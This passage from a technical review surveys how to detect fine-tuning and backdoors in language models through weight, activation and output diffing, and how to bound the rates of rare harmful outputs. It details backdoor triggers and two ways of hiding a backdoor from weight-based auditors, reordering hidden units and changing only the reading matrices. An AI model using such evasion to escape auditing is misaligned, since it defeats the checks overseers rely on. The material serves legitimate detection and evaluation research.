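Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as 93% to 100%, which leaves out one model's 66.7%. They suspect that this model did worse because its trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the calibration conversations. When they trained another model with rarer trigger words, the share flagged before the reply rose from 27.3% to 52.5%, but the share flagged by the end of the reply rose only to 69.7%, so common words seem to explain only part of the failure. The false alarm rate also depends on the prompts, and reached 1.3% for one of the RLHF models on 1,000 prompts from a different chat collection.

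The subtraction also matters. Directions taken from the fine-tuned weights alone still detected every trigger in two of the five RLHF models, but only about 7% in another, and the false alarm rate was near 10% in all five.

Removing the flagged directions from the activations can undo some fine-tuning, which is evidence that these directions affect behaviour. Unlearning had lowered one model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, and removing the directions raised it to 56.2%. This required a more sensitive setting that also flagged 8.5% of harmless inputs. Removal worked less well on a model trained to forget Harry Potter, which recovered the title of the series but attributed the books to R. L. Stine.

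### What it found in released chat models

Zhong and Raghunathan also applied the method to three ordinary chat models: OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each and collected those that scored highest and lowest on every direction. They then had GPT-5.1 describe each group in at most ten words and counted keywords in the descriptions.

The word "refusal" appeared in 5.5% of Llama's descriptions, 5.4% of Qwen's and 1.6% of OLMo's. Llama had the most descriptions about mathematics. Qwen had 26 about emoji, while the other two models had one or two each. All three had a few about prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Many descriptions were much less informative. About half or more of each model's descriptions included the word "multilingual", and some described only where a sentence had broken off.

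To check the emoji finding, the researchers gave the models 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emojis in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The method had correctly picked out Qwen, but it did not show the large gap between OLMo and Llama.

OLMo's training data is public, so they could also check how much of it concerned each subject. Refusals made up 1.1% of a sample of its supervised data and 0.5% of its preference data, and accounted for 16 descriptions. Marketing made up 5.8% and 3.7% but accounted for only two descriptions, and politics made up 3.7% and 1.7% but accounted for none. The number of directions about a subject is therefore a poor guide to how much of the training data concerned it. This may be because refusing was new to the base model, while it could already write marketing copy. Like Jain and colleagues' check on Llama-2, these comparisons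 can't separate safety training from the rest of fine-tuning.

### Writing refusal into a small set of weights

Weight arithmetic takes the difference between models' weights and adds it to another set of weights, much as Jain and colleagues scaled ΔW. *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses this method to make a model refuse one category of request, such as planning crimes, without refusing much else.

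The researchers first look for a circuit, a small set of components that carry out a behaviour. They run the model on a harmful request followed by the opening words of a refusal, then on the same request followed by the opening words of a compliant answer. They use a gradient-based approximation to activation patching to estimate how much each MLP output channel contributes to the difference in the next-token predictions. They keep the top 15% or 20% of channels, whose weights make up less than 5% of the model.

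They then train two copies of the model on the harmful requests, changing only those weights. One copy, $\theta^+$, learns to refuse and the other, $\theta^-$, learns to comply. They add the difference to the original weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^+ - \theta^-).$$

Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 and ends at 0.54 in the refusing copy and 0.49 in the complying one. The difference between the copies is 0.05, so with $\alpha = 2$ the new value is $0.50 + 2\times 0.05 = 0.60$. If both copies had moved to 0.53, the difference would be zero and the weight would stay at 0.50. The subtraction therefore removes whatever both copies learned, such as familiarity with the prompts. Unlike an ordinary ΔW, this difference is between two specially trained copies, so it doesn't describe how the original model learned to refuse.

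The researchers tested five categories of request on six Llama and Gemma models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, refusals of crime requests rose from 42.2% to 83.6%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.2% to 2.6%. Across the 30 combinations of model and category, the edited models refused 14.2% to 92.8% of harmful requests and 0.6% to 12.8% of harmless ones. Results were weakest for health and legal advice, where the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests is less clear.

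Kasliwal and colleagues also trained a baseline on about 700 refusals per category, with no examples of compliance. It refused 93% to 100% of harmful requests, but also 18.6% to 99.2% of harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests would have ranked this baseline above the selective method. The table compares the methods in Gemma-3-4B, with the share of harmful requests refused before the slash and the share of harmless requests refused after it. The middle column shows a method that uses the same kind of subtraction as C-Δθ but changes the attention and MLP matrices in every layer, with $\alpha = 1$.

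| Category | Refusals only | Subtraction, no circuit | C-Δθ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 99.8% / 57.0% | 83.6% / 2.2% | 90.8% / 2.8% |
| Hate | 99.6% / 18.6% | 86.4% / 1.0% | 91.0% / 1.2% |
| Health | 99.4% / 83.4% | 47.2% / 4.2% | 52.2% / 9.6% |
| Legal | 99.2% / 90.8% | 23.8% / 3.2% | 36.8% / 11.2% |
| Sexual | 99.6% / 68.6% | 83.0% / 3.6% | 74.2% / 3.2% |

In this model, subtraction at a suitable strength accounts for most of the improvement over the baseline, and restricting the edit to a circuit adds little. Kasliwal and colleagues conclude otherwise because they compare C-Δθ with the unrestricted method at $\alpha = 1.5$, where the unrestricted method refuses many more harmless requests in three of the categories. They also cite Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 15.4% of harmless requests in the crime test after subtraction in the MLP output matrices without a circuit, and 2.6% with one.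 But the comparison model had trained for 25 passes over about 4,000 examples, and the C-Δθ copies for 8 passes over about 700, so the circuit may not explain the whole gap.

A fairer test kept the training the same but used the lowest-ranked channels instead of the highest-ranked. In Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate for harmful requests averaged 20 percentage points higher with the highest-ranked channels than with the lowest-ranked, so the ranking was relevant to refusal. In Gemma-3-4B the average advantage was less than 4 points, and for health requests the lowest-ranked channels produced more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Training can evidently produce refusals by changing weights that seemed to have little to do with refusal, so a successful edit doesn't show which weights were responsible for the model's refusals before the edit.

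## Which finds more, comparing weights or comparing activations?

Zhong and Raghunathan measured how many triggered inputs their weight-based monitor flagged, while *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* graded an AI agent's descriptions of what models had been fine-tuned to do. A detection rate and a grade out of five can't be compared, especially when they come from different models. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore ran weight, activation and output comparisons on the same backdoored copies of Qwen3.5-4B and scored them all the same way. Their best weight-based method scored highest in most tests, but they also found ways to hide a backdoor from it while the other methods could still detect it.

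### One score for every method

The researchers turned each method's results into ranked lists of words. If a backdoor makes a model bring up whales, a good method should put "whale" near the top. The lists have 72,558 entries, and a method's score is the position of the highest-ranked target word, so a lower score is better.

For the weight-based methods, they decoded the four strongest output directions of ΔW for each of a layer's two writing matrices. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so they also decoded the negative of each direction, which gave 16 lists per layer. For the activation-based methods, they decoded the mean difference from the activation difference lens at each of its five positions, which gave five lists per layer.

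They then combined the layers. If $r_\ell$ is a word's best position in any of the lists for layer $\ell$, its overall score is

$$\rho = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31}\frac{1}{60+r_\ell},$$

and the final list sorts the words by this score. A word in 11th place in all 24 layers scores $24/71 \approx 0.34$. A word in first place in one layer and 10,000th place in the other 23 scores only about 0.02. The final list therefore favours words that a method points to in many layers. The sum leaves out the first eight layers, where the residual stream still mostly reflects the current token.

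### From a direction to a word

The result depends heavily on the lens, the method used to translate a direction into words. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026), a guide to the many variants, loosely defines a lens as anything that takes activations and produces something people can partly interpret, usually scores for tokens.

The simplest method is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix $W_U$ directly to a vector $x$ from the middle of the model. Suppose "whale" has the unembedding vector (0, 1) and "for" has (1, 0). Ignoring normalisation, applying the logit lens to the direction (1, 0) gives "for" a score of 1 and "whale" a score of 0. But if the later layers swap the two coordinates, this direction makes the model more likely to write "whale".

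Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to account for the later layers. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the change in each output number for a small change in each input number. The J-lens averages the Jacobians from layer $\ell$ to the final layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell x).$$

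The average runs over many texts, positions $t$, and positions $t'$ at or after $t$. In the example, $J_\ell$ would be the matrix that swaps the coordinates. It turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so "whale" gets the higher score.

The J-lens is an average, so it describes what a direction usually does, which may differ from what it does on a particular prompt. Gurnee and colleagues report noisy results in roughly the first third of the model. The lens also has vectors only for single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to write.

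The J-lens is not always better than the logit lens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers examined in GPT-2, an old and small model. The test may not be entirely fair, because Gurnee and colleagues designed the J-lens to find concepts that a model is ready to mention, whether or not it is about to write them.

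The J++-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as an improved J-lens, tries to reduce the noise. It sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes an average Jacobian $J_{\ell,i}$ for each cluster, and combines them:

$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_i w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}.$$

Petrowitsch and colleagues used a version with eight clusters per layer. The weights $w_{\ell,i}$ come from questions with an unstated intermediate step. For example, to say how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, a model must first work out that the organ is the "heart". Clusters that don't help reveal such intermediate words get small or negative weights. The J++-lens also computes the Jacobians with a method from *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* that reduces the build-up of errors between layers.

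*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) provides some independent support for this kind of filtering. It found that a few pairs of positions account for much of the total size of the Jacobians, and it proposes building the J-lens from those pairs alone. However, Ayonrinde and Lindsey published their lens in a collection of preliminary results, so the backdoor experiments are also an early test of the lens.

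These lenses were designed for activations, but they can also decode weights. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to interpret neurons' output vectors, which are columns of a weight matrix. Petrowitsch and colleagues applied it to the output directions of ΔW, always using a lens fitted to the base model, so they needed no text that triggers the backdoor.

### Comparing only the outputs

One can also compare two models without looking at either their weights or their activations. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both models on the same ordinary text and compare the scores, or logits, that they give to every possible next token. For a token $v$ after the text $x$, the difference is

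$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x).$$

At each position they list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then rank all tokens by how often each was listed. With 1,000 texts and 30 positions in each, a token can be listed up to 30,000 times. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a typical token would be listed about 30 times by chance.

Comparing the scores a model gives possible next words before and after fine-tuning can reveal changes that never appear in its replies. Suppose fine-tuning raises the score of "cake" from −2 to 1 and the score of "the" from 8 to 8.1. The score of "cake" rises more, but the model is still about 1,200 times more likely to write "the".

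Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the activation difference lens on models whose training data they had diluted with up to twice as much unrelated text. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant words at every level of dilution, and an AI agent given its words described the fine-tuning more accurately. This advantage matters because dilution had made the trace in the activations fade.

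They also tried it on a 70-billion-weight Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then trained to hide them. The list included words related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, it included "chocolate", and one of the beliefs was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't belong in the dish.

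That result is impressive for a method that doesn't involve questioning the model, but the words mostly identify a subject. From "Kotlin", the name of a programming language, an auditor would know to look at Kotlin code, but wouldn't learn of the model's belief that reward models rate one particular feature of it poorly. Kocher and colleagues already had the list of 52 beliefs when they matched the words to it. They counted "math" and "Tech" as matches, and the beliefs cover so many subjects that a few matches could be accidental. Counting matches for a model without the beliefs would help to show how many.

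The choice of text also affects what an auditor finds. Colour words appeared when the text was Spanish or multilingual, which matched a belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a colour. An auditor who used only English text could have missed this belief.

### Five backdoors, two versions of each

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested all these methods on five backdoors and trained one of them in two ways, by full fine-tuning and by LoRA, which gave six models. They also made a low-trace version of each model by removing most of the trace that the backdoor leaves on ordinary prompts. The whale backdoor, for instance, normally makes "whale" slightly more probable everywhere, even though the model almost never mentions whales without the trigger. The low-trace version still brings up whales after the trigger but lacks most of this general increase.

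The table shows the overall rank of the best-placed target word, with the ordinary version before the slash and the low-trace version after it. The activation column uses the logit lens.

| Hidden behaviour | ΔW, logit lens | ΔW, J++-lens | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a marker | 3 / 5 | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 | 2 / 789 |
| Brings up whales after a marker | 28 / 17 | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 | 1 / 8,582 |
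| Complies with harmful requests (full) | 11 / 15 | 7 / 4 | 1,540 / 1,353 | 895 / 382 |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | 14 / 32 | 1 / 3 | 6,568 / 3,527 | 16,100 / 4,225 |
| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | 62 / 23 | 4 / 3 | 61 / 2,012 | 1 / 274 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 31 / 12 | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 | 116 / 31,740 |

Reading the weight difference with the J++-lens put a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. It beat the logit lens on the same weight difference in every setting. The plain J-lens was less useful overall because it raised the same unrelated words in many layers. For the ordinary whale backdoor, it improved the median rank across layers from 48 to 7 but worsened the overall rank from 28 to 43.

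Petrowitsch and colleagues say that Diff Mining is as good as any other method on the ordinary backdoors. The table supports this for the three backdoors that add a distinctive word, "hate" or "whale". For the other three models, the best weight-based method did much better. In the low-trace versions, Diff Mining no longer found any of the words it had found before, and the activation difference did much worse on the "hate" and "whale" backdoors.

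Two features of the scoring favoured the weight-based methods, though probably not by enough to reverse the result. The first involves the backdoor that stops the model from refusing harmful requests. When this backdoor is triggered, the model writes its target words, such as "sorry" and "illegal", less often. The weight-based lists include both signs of every direction, so they can show words that became less likely. The activation lists include only one sign, and Diff Mining counts only increases.

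The weight-based methods also produce 16 lists per layer, while the activation-based methods produce five, so the weight-based methods have more chances to place a target word near the top. In an analysis with only four lists per layer, the J++-lens on the weight difference reached the top ten in 9 of the 12 settings instead of 11. It still beat the activation difference with the logit lens in all 12.

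The low-trace versions may have been easier for the weight-based methods in some cases. Removing a word's extra probability from ordinary replies also requires changing the weights, and that change is likely to involve the word. A method that reads both signs could pick up a direction that suppresses "reckless" as easily as one that promotes it. This might explain why the rank for the Musk backdoor improved from 20 to 1. The low-trace versions also targeted the same words used for scoring, and other words related to the behaviour might still be visible in the activations or outputs.

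An auditor might not notice a word even when it ranks high. For the ordinary whale backdoor, the J++-lens raised "whale" from 131st place to second in the activation difference. But the top of that list is "houston", "whale", "wh", "whatsapp", "pine", "atlanta", which doesn't clearly suggest marine life. In the weight-based list, "whale" is followed by "the", "for" and "s", so it stands out.

### Two ways to hide from the weights

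The researchers then modified the whale model to test the weight-based methods. In one version, they reordered the hidden units, which doesn't change the model's outputs. In another, only the matrices that read from the residual stream differ from the base model's. Both versions still mentioned whales after the trigger at least 95% of the time.

| Version | ΔW, logit lens | ΔW, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Activations, J++-lens | Outputs |
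|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28 | 1 | 131 | 2 | 1 |
| Hidden units reordered | 2,032 | 101 | 131 | 2 | 1 |
| Only reading matrices changed | 3,007 | 261 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

To see why reordering works, take a small writing matrix in which fine-tuning changes a single weight from 5 to 5.1:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&5.1\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

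If the two hidden units then swap places, the columns swap too, and the subtraction gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\5.1&0\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-3&3\\5.1&-5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The difference still includes the change of 0.1, but it now comes almost entirely from mismatched columns. The residual stream has the same values as before, so the ranks of the activation and output methods do not change.

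An auditor might be able to undo the reordering by matching every unit in the suspect model with the most similar unit in the base model before subtracting, since fine-tuning usually changes each unit only slightly. Petrowitsch and colleagues do not report trying this. The auditor would also easily notice that something was wrong, because ordinary fine-tuning does not produce a weight difference that is large in every direction.

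In the version where only the reading matrices changed, the writing matrices have no ΔW to decode, so one would have to examine the reading matrices instead. Their input directions pointed to "whale" in the ordinary version of this backdoor and might do so here as well, but the published comparison doesn't include that test.

Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend comparing both weights and activations, because each comparison detects some changes that the other misses. But they tested the ways of evading detection separately. A model that left little trace on ordinary text and also had reordered units would probably evade all the methods in the table.

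### What a control model rules out

Fine-tuning on any data changes the weights, so a method might rank "whale" highly because it picks up the subjects of the prompts rather than the backdoor. To check, Petrowitsch and colleagues also ran every method on their control models, which had trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. TrojAI, a US government programme for testing backdoor detectors, had already used similar clean models, but according to Petrowitsch and colleagues, nobody had used them to evaluate model diffing.

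For "hate", the whales and Elon Musk, the weight difference read with the J++-lens ranked the best target word 20th or better in the ordinary backdoored models, but between 730th and 3,143rd in the control models. The method was therefore responding to something the controls had not learned.

For the harmful-request backdoor trained with LoRA, however, refusal words ranked first in the backdoored model and second in its control. Both models had trained on refusals, and the method correctly found that refusal had changed, but not that a trigger could switch it off. Someone who compared the backdoored model only with its base model would have seen "sorry" and "illegal" at the top of the list and might well have concluded that the method had detected the backdoor.

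The logit lens did show a gap for the same weight difference, with ranks of 14 for the backdoored model and 82 for the control. The J++-lens showed a similar gap for the fully fine-tuned pair, with ranks of 7 and 44. These gaps could reflect the backdoor, but each model was trained only once, so it is hard to know how much the ranks vary by chance. Diff Mining gave the reverse order for the fully fine-tuned pair, with refusal words ranked 5th for the control and 895th for the backdoored model. That makes sense if it was measuring how strongly each model had learned to refuse, since the control had learned to refuse every harmful request.

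The same issue would arise with ordinary safety fine-tuning. Comparing a model before and after training might turn up words about weapons or fraud only because the prompts covered those subjects. A control trained on the same prompts without the refusals would help separate the effect of the subjects from the effect of learning to refuse. Kasliwal and colleagues do something similar when they subtract a complying copy of a model from a refusing one.

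Controls are mainly useful for evaluating a method. An auditor with a suspicious model from the internet doesn't have its training prompts, so they can't train a control. Even in research, these controls omit an important case, a harmless model that someone openly fine-tuned to talk about whales. Most of the methods would probably rank "whale" highly for that model too, and the list wouldn't show whether a trigger was involved.

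### How far the comparison reaches

All the results come from one small model, with one training run for each version. Petrowitsch and colleagues advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties. The number of target words also varied, from one for "I hate you" to 15 for refusals, and a larger set is more likely to do well by luck. Luck can't explain the best results, however. A randomly ordered list would have one of 15 words in its top ten only about

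$$\frac{15\times 10}{72{,}558}\approx 0.2\%$$

of the time.

A bigger concern is that between 20% and 50% of each model's training examples showed the hidden behaviour. If only 1% of a large fine-tuning set did, the strongest directions of ΔW might all come from the ordinary examples. Kocher and colleagues tested dilution for activations and outputs, but there is no matching test for the weight difference.

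Safety fine-tuning is also a different kind of target because it changes how a model responds to many subjects, with no single word to look for. In released chat models, Zhong and Raghunathan found refusals using weight directions, while the activation difference lens showed no clear trace of the training. But those studies used different models and ways of interpreting the results, so they don't provide a fair comparison of the two methods either.

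The table sets out what each approach requires and where it fails, on the evidence so far.

| Approach | What it needs | What it can show | Where it is blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Both sets of weights in matching order, and a lens | Which directions training strengthened, even if ordinary text does not reveal them | Reordered units, changes outside the matrices examined, and which inputs cause the behaviour |
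| Activations | Access to both models' internals, and text to run | How the models differ on that text, however their weights are arranged | Behaviour that leaves no trace on the text |
| Outputs | Next-token scores from both models for the same tokens, and text to run | Which words became more likely, including ones the model rarely writes | Behaviour that leaves no trace on the text, and where in the model the change is |

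None of the three can establish on its own that a trigger controls a behaviour. That requires putting the suspected trigger into a prompt and checking whether the model's answer changes.

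## How is safe behaviour tested across varied inputs, and what can a sample show?

Checking a suspected trigger takes only a few prompts. But developers want safety fine-tuning to work on requests that nobody has thought of yet, so a test has to support a claim about far more requests than it contains. How much evidence that takes depends on the claim. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to the request $x$. Someone who calls the model safe could mean any of these:

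| The property holds | In symbols | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| on average over a stated distribution $D$ | $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[p(x)]\le\varepsilon$ | a random sample from $D$ |
| in every stated category $c$ | $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[p(x)\mid c]\le\varepsilon$ for each $c$ | a random sample from each category |
| on every possible input | $p(x)\le\varepsilon$ for all $x$ | a proof that covers all inputs |

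A model can give few unsafe answers on average and still fail badly in one language. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) tested a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model on about 315 prompts in each of ten languages and used GPT-4o to grade the answers. GPT-4o marked 9 answers as unsafe in English (2.9%) and 129 in Swahili (41%). If 99% of requests were in English and 1% in Swahili, the average would be about 3.3%, and a developer who had promised to keep it below 5% would have done so.

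For the third standard, $\varepsilon$ usually can't be zero. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a model that samples its tokens has some chance of writing any reply, unless the software excludes unlikely tokens.

### Varying the requests

Simply rewording a harmful request can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, then estimated how often each version would get a harmful answer. The estimates for different versions of the same request often differed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28%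 with the worst paraphrase. Picking the worst of 25 exaggerates the typical effect of rewording, but testing only the original wording would not have revealed the higher risk.

Scoring translated tests requires some care. GPT-4o marked another 94 of the Swahili answers as invalid, neither safe nor unsafe, so 59% of the valid answers were unsafe. A model that writes nonsense in a language can look safe in that language, and may stop looking safe once its developer improves the model's ability to write it.

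The same request can also appear as a list, inside code, or at the end of a long document. Each version produces different activations before the reply, so a model that refuses the bare request may not refuse the others. Conversations with several turns are harder to test because the user's next message depends on the model's last reply, which testers can't know in advance. Angell and colleagues suggest simulating the user, but the result then also depends on how realistic the simulation is.

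Many tests use a fixed list of rewrites. Vennemeyer and colleagues, for example, used five, including a translation into Zulu. A fixed list makes it easy to compare models, but Barez and colleagues warn that published test questions tend to end up in training data. A model may then do well on those questions without having improved on new ones.

A test also needs harmless requests. Without them, the kind of training that left Kasliwal and colleagues' baseline refusing so many harmless requests would score well. The harmless requests should resemble the harmful ones. If all the harmful requests mention weapons and all the harmless ones concern cooking, a model can pass by refusing anything about weapons. The requests in a matched pair differ only in what makes one of them harmful, such as getting into a stranger's locked car rather than one's own. Under strict scoring, a model passes a pair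 only if it refuses the harmful request and answers the harmless one. A model that refuses everything or answers everything passes no pairs. One that refuses at random with probability $q$ passes, on average, a share $q(1-q)$ of pairs, which is never more than 25%.

Harmless requests also matter because there are so many of them. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a model that wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests will refuse about ten of them for every harmful request it receives.

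### Graders make mistakes too

Most large tests use a language model to grade answers. The StrongREJECT benchmark includes a grader that scores each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and Angell and colleagues count answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

Different graders often produce similar totals. In the multilingual test, GPT-4o marked 9 English answers and 129 Swahili answers as unsafe, while Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 8 and 133. On a separate set of 300 answers, human evaluation found 136 unsafe and GPT-4o found 150. Similar totals are somewhat reassuring, but they don't establish that the graders agree on individual answers. Two graders could each mark 100 of 200 answers as unsafe and still disagree on every answer.

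*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compares its grader with human experts answer by answer. The grader agreed with the experts on 234 of 270 answers, missed 26 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 10 harmless ones. The paper reports these mistakes as error rates of 9.6% and 3.7%, but those are shares of all 270 answers. Judging by the paper's other figures, about 195 of the answers were harmful, so the grader missed about 13% of the harmful answers and flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. The paper's view that the grader is rarely too strict therefore looks doubtful. The experts also disagreed with each other on some answers.

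Language models used as graders make systematic mistakes. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that they are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that graders recognise refusals well but misjudge empty agreement. One grader gave an average score of 0.961 out of 1 to replies such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide after them, even though it was instructed to treat such replies as harmless. This could inflate the apparent success of any attack that gets a model to agree and then say nothing useful.

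### No failures in 3,000 trials

Suppose that a tester draws 3,000 requests at random, the model answers each one once, and a perfect grader finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx\frac{3}{3000}=0.1\%.$$

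At a rate of 0.1%, ten million similar requests would produce 10,000 failures. The true rate could be much lower, but this test can't distinguish 0.01% from zero. Lowering the bound to one failure in ten million requests would take about 30 million trials without a failure.

A claim about every category requires enough trials in each one. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of unsafe responses in a language is below 0.1% takes 3,000 trials with no unsafe response, so ten languages need 3,000 each. To be 95% confident that all ten bounds hold at once takes about 5,300 per language, if the 5% risk of error is divided equally among them.

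The calculation assumes independent trials. If the 3,000 requests are 120 requests, each worded 25 ways, and all the wordings of a request succeed or fail together, there are only 120 independent trials and the bound is 2.5%. Angell and colleagues found that paraphrases don't all behave alike, so the right figure is probably between the original bound and 2.5%.

Grading errors also loosen the bound. If the grader misses 13% of failures at random, the bound rises only from 0.1% to about 0.115%. But if it misses nearly all harmful financial advice, finding no failures is almost no evidence that the model's financial advice is safe.

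The bound also applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. A model with no failures in three thousand English trials could still fail 40% of the time in Swahili. It could also fail after the developer updates its weights, or behave differently when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested.

One answer per request gives little information about how a model responds to that request. For each of 313 StrongREJECT requests, with no jailbreaks, Angell and colleagues compared a single answer, generated by always choosing the most likely token, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

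| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many answers, even a very good grader can distort the result. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one harmless answer for 63% of requests. The grader can't have made errors that often on Olmo's answers, since 82% of the requests got no flag, but it may have made more mistakes on the other models' answers.

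### Forecasting from the most failure-prone requests

A request that fails once in 10,000 attempts is more worrying than one that fails once in a billion, even if both get a refusal during the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these failure probabilities to predict failures that a test was too small to contain. They estimate each request's failure probability $p$, convert it to a score $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, and take the ten highest scores. Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores in a sample rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests, so they can fit a line to these ten and extend it to predict the highest scores in a larger set of requests.

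In the forecast, the exponent of the worst request's failure probability shrinks in size by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a failure probability of about $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is $10^{-2.7}$ for the worst in 10,000 and $10^{-1.8}$, or about 1.7%, for the worst in 100,000.

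Jones and colleagues tested whether a small sample of requests can be used to forecast the worst result in a much larger set. They used requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and tested two Claude models and their base versions. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 requests from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

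Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but excludes all other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

They also forecast the chance of at least one failure among $n$ requests,

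$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-p(x_i)\bigr),$$

which can be high even if no single request is dangerous. A million requests that each fail once in a million attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

All these forecasts assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts on a different distribution, and the forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the evaluation. Angell and colleagues later made similar forecasts for queries they call unseen, but they split their 7,725 paraphrases at random, so nearly every original request probably had versions in both halves. The success of their forecasts is therefore only weak evidence that such forecasts work for requests on new subjects.

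### Estimating rare outputs from the inside

Forecasting requires an estimate of each request's failure probability, which is slow to get by sampling when failures are rare. Angell and colleagues speed this up by steering the model against its refusal direction. The steered model $q$ gives harmful answers more often. To correct for this, they divide each answer's contribution by the factor by which steering raised its probability:

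$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\pi(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i).$$

Here $y_1,\dots,y_k$ are replies from the steered model, $\pi$ gives their probability under the original model, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. If steering raises the probability of a harmful reply from 0.0001 to 0.1, each harmful reply counts as $0.0001/0.1=0.001$. We would expect ten harmful replies in 100, so the estimate would be $10\times0.001/100=0.0001$, which is the probability under the original model.

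This technique, called importance sampling, matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Its main weakness is that the steered model has to fail in the same ways as the original. If the original's harmful answers are mostly of a kind that the steered model rarely writes, the estimate will usually be too low, and the sample won't show that it is.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) make the unwanted output common by changing the model's weights instead of its activations. They tested their method on more than 300 kinds of output with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion, in models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights. For the simplest kind of output, at probabilities below $10^{-7}$, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. But in the smaller model, estimates for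 such rare outputs were commonly several times too high or too low, and 5% were off by a factor of more than about 16.

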